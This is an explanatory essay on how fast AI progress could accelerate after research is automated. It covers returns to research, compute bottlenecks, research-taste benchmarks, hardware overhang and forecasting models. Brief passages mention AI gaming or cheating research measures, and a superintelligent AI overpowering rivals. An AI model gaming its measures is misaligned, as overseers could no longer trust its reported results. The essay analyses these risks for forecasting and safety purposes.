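But a low r doesn't rule out a fast start. If full automation cuts the first doubling to one month, every time in the table falls to a sixth of its value. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress from all sources, though it would start with AI that can already do all AI research.

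How far progress can go also depends on how much room software has to improve. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), today's language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood, and the best possible software is probably far more efficient than the brain. Just matching the brain would take about 17 doublings of efficiency. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty about these limits is much wider than the simulations assumed. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

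Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, give a more recent estimate based on historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r for these areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

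This calculation may underestimate the speed of takeoff, because its first doubling takes as long as one does today. It leaves out the immediate speedup that millions of new AI researchers might bring.

But it may also be too fast, because it uses an average estimate that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If twice as many researchers made progress exactly twice as fast, and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last. The tenfold increase would then take about 23 months, which is still short compared with most forecasts of how long governments need to respond to a new technology.

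### How quickly AI can build its successor

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small advance in software immediately helped produce the next. In practice a lab must first design a change, train or adjust a model, and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

A minimum generation time rules out the most extreme outcome, in which ability rises toward infinity by a particular date. If each round takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however large the gain from each round. Progress can still accelerate if the gains keep growing. If each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles at a constant percentage rate once rounds stop getting shorter.

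That rate could still be very high. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If three months were the minimum for a round, and each round doubled software efficiency, efficiency could rise sixteenfold a year, compared with fourfold at the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimate for today. Labs might also avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go.

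Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress would begin at a steady rate set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortened each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a much higher but roughly constant rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. Takeoff would then be fast if AI reached superintelligence during the acceleration or soon after it. Ord thinks even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

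The shortest rounds may contribute little by themselves. An AI could redesign its own scaffolding repeatedly within minutes, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model also improves. So although software is the fastest of the three loops, its speed probably depends on slower steps such as training.

### The trouble with measuring r

The historical estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas that Chan and colleagues use, the 90% range includes values below 1, where progress would slow down. The figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which argues that the available measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect. Ho and Whitfill estimate effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which can miss people in neighboring fields whose work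 helps, or include people whose work has little to do with the progress being measured. Existing estimates for AI research also measure the compute needed to train a model, although the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends more directly on how much compute each one uses to run.

The most serious doubt is that some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from having more chips, since labs' computing power grew rapidly over the same years as their research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Henry Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds more generally that the software advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test. If so, r would be lower during an explosion on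 a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past. This is a bigger problem than imprecise data because it biases the estimates upward in the case that matters for a software explosion.

Chan and colleagues, who raise this problem themselves, also give reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out gains from scaffolding and from further training after the main run. A smarter AI may also be worth more than many extra copies of a weaker one, just as many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. And AI might learn more from small experiments, or run large ones with less compute. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much these factors add to r, so we can't assume that they cancel out the effect of growing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much depends on whether AI researchers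 can make up for scarce chips.

Better data would help researchers estimate r. An experiment could give several research teams the same compute but different amounts of AI labor, and compare their progress. Chan and colleagues want labs to report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI that does research. But even a precise estimate of r today would leave the length of takeoff uncertain, because r has to fall below 1 eventually, as software nears its limits. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will become explosive. If r is 1.2 when AI takes over research but drops below 1 after three doublings, software will be only eight times as efficient when progress starts to slow.

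## The case that difficulty makes arrival late and takeoff gradual

Forethought and Cotra both think that if every improvement in AI takes a great deal of work, money or time, AGI will come late, and progress beyond it will probably be slow for the same reason. This is the argument about returns to research in reverse, since a low r both delays AGI and slows takeoff.

Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The group thinks progress after automation would probably be slower with each later date. If automation came in 2045, people might have a large supply of human-level AI labor to help them while takeoff was still under way.

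Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a model of AI research in which a single number, β, stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Returns to research are then:

r = λη / β

Here λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and η is the percentage by which a 1% advance in AI technology raises the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute. While research effort grows steadily, the logarithmic growth rate of AI's efficiency is r times that of research effort. Doubling β therefore halves both r and the pace of progress before takeoff.

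In Tadepalli's central estimates, research effort at the leading labs grows about 2.4-fold a year and r is 1.07, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and a hundredfold gain takes five years. Doubling β would halve r to about 0.5, so efficiency would grow only about 1.6-fold a year and the same gain would take ten years. With r that low, progress would also slow down once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

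This reasoning applies mainly to difficulties still ahead, since everyone can already see how fast AI has improved. It also holds only if the difficulty persists after AGI arrives.

### When more researchers can't replace chips

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month. A million AI researchers could plan those experiments better and write the code faster, but they couldn't run any more of them. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how easily extra research labor can make up for scarce compute range from not at all to quite easily.

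A shortage of chips probably lengthens takeoff more than it postpones AGI. Before takeoff, labs get more chips every year, so progress continues even if chips limit it. During a takeoff lasting a year or so, the stock of chips would grow much less than the research workforce. Someone who thinks chips are the main constraint can therefore expect both AGI quite soon and a takeoff of several years, which weakens the link between late arrival and gradual takeoff.

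Choosing better experiments can partly substitute for having more chips. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each run stopped after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) or 120 hours of clock time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

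According to Sherburn, this compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year, much faster than the supply of chips. But the models' final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Both findings can be true if the last small gains in score take a lot of compute, because a slightly better researcher would then save a lot of compute.

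These results are evidence against a strict compute bottleneck, at least for small experiments with a clear score. They are weaker evidence about ideas that help only in large training runs, because nobody can test those in 40 hours on one chip.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Most calculations of a software explosion treat many copies of a weak AI as equal to a few copies of a strong one, which Tadepalli thinks is implausible. Tadepalli's model includes the three factors that, according to Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks.

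In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

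Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them. The most it can multiply research output by is:

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The number σ measures how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. For an AI that does 90% of the tasks, the maximum gain is tenfold if σ is 0, but about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. So the work that only people can do is a much weaker limit if labs can rely more on the tasks AI does well.

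Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast capability improves. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes 50% of the time, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, and counts only the software part in the estimate.

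As before, progress keeps accelerating only if returns are above 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from past AI development.

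The simulations also illustrate the common-cause argument. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Low returns make improvement slow both today and later. But existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

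The model leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments and training, so an explosion might not happen even if both conditions hold. It also assumes that the time horizon on METR's tasks is a good guide to all of AI research. That would be too optimistic if AI is much slower to learn the parts of research that are hard to check.

### Judgement that is hard to score

Developers train AI to write code by letting it try many times and rewarding programs that work. Good judgement about which research is worth doing is harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether a project was worthwhile, and people may still disagree.

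*AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026), models how much this could matter. ronbodkin built the model with Claude Fable 5.2, starting from the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, research has three stages. AI first runs small experiments, and its judgement affects how good they are. It then tries the best result at large scale, where only a share of the gain, called "transfer", survives. Finally, "validity" determines how much of the measured gain is a real improvement rather than just a better score. A lab can check transfer by running the larger experiment, so AI can learn from repeated attempts. Checking validity means catching AI that games the measure and seeing how well a system works in real use.

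The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In ronbodkin's model, judgement about transfer improves at that rate, but judgement about validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If judgement about validity also improves at the faster rate, that AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. In both cases, compute grows by about 180% a year and nobody deliberately slows AI down.

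So if one kind of judgement improves six times more slowly, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives 20 months later. Much of this delay could fall within takeoff. Coding is easy to check, so the Automated Coder might arrive almost as early as before, leaving a longer wait before AI beats the top experts at everything. But the later date depends on the 0.5, which is an assumption.

Tests suggest that AI is worse at choosing research than at carrying it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

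Studies of other kinds of research have found a similar gap. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test rewards resemblance to human researchers, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

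Sherburn's results fit this pattern, since that test gives the model a fixed problem instead of letting it choose what to work on. But none of the three studies of choosing what to research shows how quickly AI is improving at that choice, and ronbodkin's forecast depends on that rate.

### Work in the physical world

Feedback is much slower outside a computer. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, points out that a programming tool can check a lot of code and return detailed error messages in milliseconds, while an AI testing a protein has to order it from a laboratory and wait. Quinn thinks people disagree about takeoff partly because they disagree about how hard each science is. A sufficiently intelligent AI might design working nanotechnology on its first attempt, or it might need long trial and error.

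Slow physical work means AI takes longer to transform the world, but it doesn't necessarily delay AGI. Cotra describes people who expect AGI soon but little change in the physical world for a long time. Their view combines an early arrival with a gradual takeoff.

Physical and economic limits would delay both AGI and later progress if AI had to learn from the real world. The writer Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside coding will become available only when people use AI throughout the economy. If so, AI companies couldn't reach superintelligence just by doing research in their own data centers, and AGI and the progress after it would have to wait for businesses to adopt AI.

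### Skeptics of the software loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would cause runaway acceleration. He sees no such acceleration so far, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

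Naam's estimate implies a much weaker loop than the published values of r do. If he meant that r is 5 to 10 times too low, r would be 0.1 to 0.2, while the lowest value in any range Tadepalli collects is 0.4. Naam may be measuring the loop's strength in some other way, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. But his argument that ideas get harder to find can't by itself settle how strong the loop is, because estimates of r already account for this increasing difficulty.

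The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating individual tasks amounts to automating research. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In Tadepalli's terms, the share of research that only people can do would stop shrinking before it got close to zero, which would limit progress however efficient AI became. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control.

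Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the software loop more plausible than Naam does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over whether better AI could keep speeding up research with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. The feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for much confidence in this and gave it a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it over 50%.

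Patel summarizes Erdil's view as around a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. These numbers fit the common-cause argument. If an early explosion would lead to full automation, it accounts for about 20 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil gives to full automation by 2040. The other 30 come from slower routes or later explosions. If AI were still far from full automation in 2035, Erdil would have reason to think improvement was harder than the early-explosion scenario assumes.

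### Patel's replies

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he grants that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that it is less useful because it learns poorly on the job. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many easily checked measures of success. AI that was unusually good at AI research could then fit all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting AI would be better at nearly everything else too.

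One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the measures is most of the work, because developers have to turn a vague goal into something they can score without AI finding ways to cheat. Patel answered that researchers could measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on text from before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity.

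Patel also argued that advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at producing images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now work in many other fields. A real advance should therefore improve many scores, which would make it easier to distinguish from a trick that improves only one.

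Patel described a comparison of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine learning researchers can do without being experts in other subjects. AI that could replace those researchers could presumably do it too. This is a good argument against the claim that AI progress must wait for data from the wider economy, but it is weaker for later stages of training, where models learn particular kinds of work.

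These replies make the supervision bottleneck look less severe, but they barely address the shortage of chips. Even if it is easy to check whether a model trained on old text can rediscover relativity, progress on that test could be slow, because each attempt would require training a new model with a great deal of compute.

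## The case that a late arrival ends in a sudden takeoff

If AGI comes late because every improvement in AI is hard, progress after it will probably be slow too. But AGI could also come late because researchers are missing a single important idea. Present methods would then stall, perhaps for decades, while factories went on making chips. Once somebody had the idea, the hard part would be over, and the world would already have far more computing power than the new AI needed. This overhang could build up without a deliberate pause in AI development.

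### Waiting for the software

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which they presented at a philosophy conference in Munich in 2010. "Singularity" here means the explosive growth that might follow human-level AI. Several AI researchers had predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. They concluded that such AI would probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if the software took longer.

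Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives reasons to expect slow progress in software. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Faster computers helped with chess, vision and text, but better software often brought larger improvements. Progress might therefore depend on rare insights, and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

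If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its developers can afford. The intelligence explosion will then at first go no faster than hardware improves, as in Altman's later argument. If software is the constraint, hardware will have passed the necessary level long before the AI exists, so its developers can immediately run many copies of it or run it much faster. Sandberg concluded that an early explosion would start gradually and a late one would be very sharp, and he thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

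A late takeoff could still be gradual if AI remains hard to improve after it reaches human level. The bottleneck that Sandberg described could have this effect. A million copies of an AI could work in parallel, but they too would have to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. Spare hardware would help more if it made each AI think faster. According to *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), digital minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than people, but their experiments would still take time. The argument for a sudden takeoff is therefore strongest if no other hard problems remain once the missing idea is found.

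Sandberg also thought a late breakthrough would catch people unprepared, because after years of disappointing results hardly anyone would keep up costly precautions against it. He considered deliberately slowing progress in computer hardware, but doubted that anyone would want to.

### Bostrom on hardware overhang

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with a simple ratio:

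Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, from people or AI, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The difficulty of reaching human level affects when takeoff starts, while the difficulty of improving AI from there affects how long takeoff lasts, and these difficulties can be very different. Bostrom writes that if programmers spend years looking for one key insight, the AI they finally build might go from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between.

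Spare hardware would also lower recalcitrance, since buying more computers is an easy way to improve a system that already works. Bostrom adds that rapid hardware progress makes an overhang more likely, because programmers have less time to find the right program before computers have more power than it needs. He allows that the first human-level AI might instead come from a large project using expensive supercomputers. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on a PC, but not for one that already fills a supercomputer.

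*Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, includes the good objection that if cheap hardware is so useful, developers will already have used it to get to human level. The objection also applies to another overhang Bostrom described, the store of human writing that an AI could read within weeks. Language models developed much as the objection suggests, since labs bought enormous numbers of chips and trained models on much of the internet well before AGI.

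The objection doesn't apply to a method that fails completely until the missing idea is in place. But one participant pointed out that anyone who proposes such a method has to explain why it would start working so suddenly.

### What fifteen more years of chips would do

Suppose the computing power available for AI grows 1.5-fold a year, and that in 2030 it would be enough to run 10,000 copies of an AI that nobody has yet invented. If someone invents it in 2045, computing power will have grown by a factor of 1.5^15, or about 440. The same AI could then start with about 4.4 million copies. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

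| Annual growth in computing power | Increase after 5 years | Increase after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 15-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold | 440-fold |
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 33,000-fold |

Without the extra chips, running 440 times as many copies would take almost nine doublings of software efficiency. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles every six months, so this would take more than four years at today's rate. The extra chips could also run more experiments, which would ease one of the main bottlenecks in an earlier takeoff. But a developer would need to control all the chips to get all of this, and with 5% of them it could run 220,000 copies.

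Chips would keep accumulating only if someone kept paying for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes the returns to larger training runs as deeply uncertain and the costs as enormous. The second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster owned by the AI company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. If AI stopped improving, investors might stop funding today's rapid growth in chip production. If growth fell to 1.2-fold a year, computing power would increase only 15-fold over the 15-year wait.

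A large overhang therefore requires AI that falls short of AGI but still earns enough to keep chip factories expanding. This is plausible because serving customers with a useful AI takes chips even if the AI never improves.

### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a more recent version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or scaffolding developers add, and expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns roughly as the brain does. His main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and looks to him like a single general learning algorithm, simple enough for the genome to specify. Nobody knows how it works, but people's abilities show that such an algorithm is possible.

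Byrnes guesses that this kind of AI could match a person while running on about one gaming graphics chip, and that developers could even train it on one. Small groups could therefore develop it cheaply and without attracting much notice. He thinks that once it did anything that seemed relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

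Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early. An algorithm that learns from scratch has no such head start, so most of the work would go into making it useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that takes little more. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low once researchers had the right algorithm, so takeoff would be fast even if AI did nothing to improve itself.

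In 2025, Byrnes thought this AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he expects a sudden takeoff at either end of that range. If one graphics chip can run a human-level AI, the world already has a huge overhang, and 20 more years of chip production would matter much less than in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. His scenario instead links a late arrival to a sudden takeoff because the arrival date is evidence about which kind of AI has arrived. If language models lead to AGI, it will probably come early and need enormous amounts of compute. If they don't, AGI has to wait for a new algorithm that may need very little compute.

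This is a minority view. Byrnes thinks over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. His figure of one graphics chip is a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes.

### Wasteful first versions

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure the AI Futures Project's own model was correct to link short timelines with fast takeoff. Part of him thought takeoff should be "extremely fast" on longer timelines, because vast amounts of compute would have piled up and the first methods to succeed would use compute inefficiently.

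At first, these two factors partly cancel out. The number of copies a developer can run is:

Copies = compute available / compute each copy needs

If the first version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a well-designed one, 4,400 copies could run in 2045 instead of 4.4 million. Developers can still gain the missing factor of 1,000 by finding better software. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes collects estimates that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about ten halvings, or roughly five to seven years. To fit that into one year, AI would have to speed up research five- to sevenfold.

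Spare chips are a better reason to expect a sudden takeoff than wasteful software, because they are available on the first day. Wasteful software leads to a sudden takeoff only if developers can fix it quickly. They might do so faster than the record for language models suggests, since nobody would yet have made the easy improvements to a new method.

### From a first version to a good one

New methods usually need years of engineering. Byrnes notes that language models took five years to get from their beginnings in 2018 to GPT-4. He thinks a successor could develop faster, because it wouldn't need huge new data centers or a newly trained workforce of specialists.

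One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first, and that developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, making the rise in ability smoother. The commenter expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet researchers needed many years to get them this far.

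Byrnes answers that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to say what would hold the new AI back. The commenter suggests inefficiency, since the first versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, and closing that gap would take a while. The example above involves the same factor of 1,000, so closing the gap could take years without help from AI.

It is also unclear whether a small team could find the algorithm. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the first stage of training to innovations that help more at larger scale. A team with a few graphics chips could easily overlook such an idea, while a large lab in 2045 could test it at full scale immediately. This favors Kokotajlo's version of the argument over Byrnes's.

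Board games provide evidence for both sides. A version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of a single training run. But chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. The 440-fold overhang in the example would supply that increase immediately.

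For AI in general, the commenter expects smaller gains once it matches top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. A 440-fold increase would then add about 3.2 standard deviations, less than the 5.5 between skilled and strongly superhuman in the Go estimate. On these figures, spare chips would make takeoff start suddenly but wouldn't be enough to complete it.

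### If existing AI finds the idea first

A long timeline requires the idea to remain undiscovered even though AI now does research too. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, to show that everyone can miss an insight that looks simple afterwards. The problem had been open since 1859, and AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

Byrnes had two replies to the suggestion that language models would discover the new kind of AI. First, he expected the models to remain helpful tools, like search engines or programming libraries. The recent results in mathematics make this much less convincing, although a new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof. AI also still does worse in tests of choosing research directions than in tests of carrying out experiments. Second, he argued that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because the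 same dangerous period would follow. That may be right, but then AGI could arrive early. Kokotajlo likewise expects new paradigms soon after automation greatly speeds up AI research.

AI's role in research also changes what we could infer from a late arrival. If AGI still doesn't exist in 2045, huge numbers of AI systems may have spent years looking for a way to build it. If only a single, fairly simple idea were missing, they should have found it. If they haven't, AGI more likely depends on many separate advances, or on data that comes slowly from the real world. Either would make a gradual takeoff more likely.

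### A world that already has strong AI

Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world not wildly different from that of 2025, perhaps before its developers have finished testing the new AI. But by 2045, people would have had two decades to get used to capable language models. Companies would probably be using most of the chips, so anyone with a new kind of AI would have to outbid them or break into their systems. Bostrom pointed out that investors would bid up the price of computing until running one more digital worker cost about as much as it earned. A lone developer might then struggle to use much of the overhang at first.

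Byrnes doubts that this would help much. Even if mediocre AGIs had been in wide use for five years, he argues, a far more intelligent AI would find opportunities they had missed, and could outbid or overpower them. His argument depends on how much more intelligent the new AI is. If weaker versions of the new algorithm came first, as the commenter expects, companies and governments would have some chance to adapt to each one.

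Strong language models also make takeoff harder to measure. Suppose they automate all coding by 2028 and then stall until a brain-like algorithm leads to superintelligence in 2045. Takeoff then lasts 17 years if measured from the Automated Coder milestone, but it might last a few months if measured from when the new algorithm first looks promising.

### How often technologies jump

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, though he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases. AI Impacts looked for large jumps in 38 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers mostly examined technologies that already seemed to have jumps, so the share for all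 technologies is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

On average, each of the 38 trends had a 0.1% chance per year of a large jump, or about 1.5% over 15 years. The chance may be higher for modern technology, since some of the trends go back centuries and most of the jumps Grace found came after 1800.

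Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, are a good example of a missing discovery. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later one of these ceramics superconducted above 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons were an even bigger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

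A jump can also happen when a technology improves steadily but can't yet do a particular job. Early airplanes got faster every year but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. When one flew across nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. A new kind of AI could likewise improve with little notice until it suddenly overtook language models. Grace thinks that people who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew.

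Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image labelling, had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in labelling images. It is probably the closest precedent in AI for what Byrnes describes, since a neglected method overtook the established ones, but GPT-4 came 11 years later.

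## How forecasting models tie arrival dates to takeoff speed

Each of the four views stresses a different unknown: spare chips, returns to research, the difficulty of AGI, or a missing idea. Forecasting models combine several of these unknowns and can show how each affects both the date of AGI and the length of takeoff. Some unknowns link early AGI to a fast takeoff and others link it to a gradual one, so the correlation in a forecast depends on which unknown the forecaster is most unsure about.

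### A toy model

Suppose AGI needs 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's largest training run, and developers add 1 OOM a year. Once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, it speeds up research, and developers add 2 OOMs a year. Takeoff lasts from then until AGI, which can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson calls the extra effective compute needed between those two points the effective FLOP gap.

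If the gap is 4 OOMs, AI reaches the 20% mark after the first 2 OOMs, in year 2. The other 4 OOMs take two years, so AGI arrives in year 4. If the gap is 1 OOM, AI reaches the 20% mark only in year 5, and AGI follows half a year later. The narrower gap makes takeoff much shorter, but AGI arrives a year and a half later because people have to cover most of the distance to AGI without much help from AI.

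| Change from the starting case | AGI arrives | Takeoff lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (6 OOMs to AGI, 4-OOM gap) | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Gap of 1 OOM | Year 5.5 | 6 months |
| Double the base speed | Year 2 | 1 year |
| 9 OOMs to AGI | Year 7 | 2 years |
| 9 OOMs to AGI and a 6-OOM gap | Year 6 | 3 years |

Let D be the number of OOMs to AGI, G the gap, v the base speed, and m the factor by which AI's help multiplies that speed. Then:

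Takeoff = G / (m × v)

Arrival = (D − G) / v + G / (m × v)

A higher v or m shortens both times, so anyone who is mainly unsure about the speed of progress should expect a faster takeoff if AGI arrives early. A higher G lengthens takeoff but brings AGI forward, so uncertainty about the gap links early AGI with a slower takeoff. A higher D by itself delays AGI and leaves takeoff unchanged, so the arrival date then doesn't help predict takeoff speed. But if AGI that is harder to reach also comes with a wider gap, as in the last row of the table, a later arrival goes with a longer takeoff.

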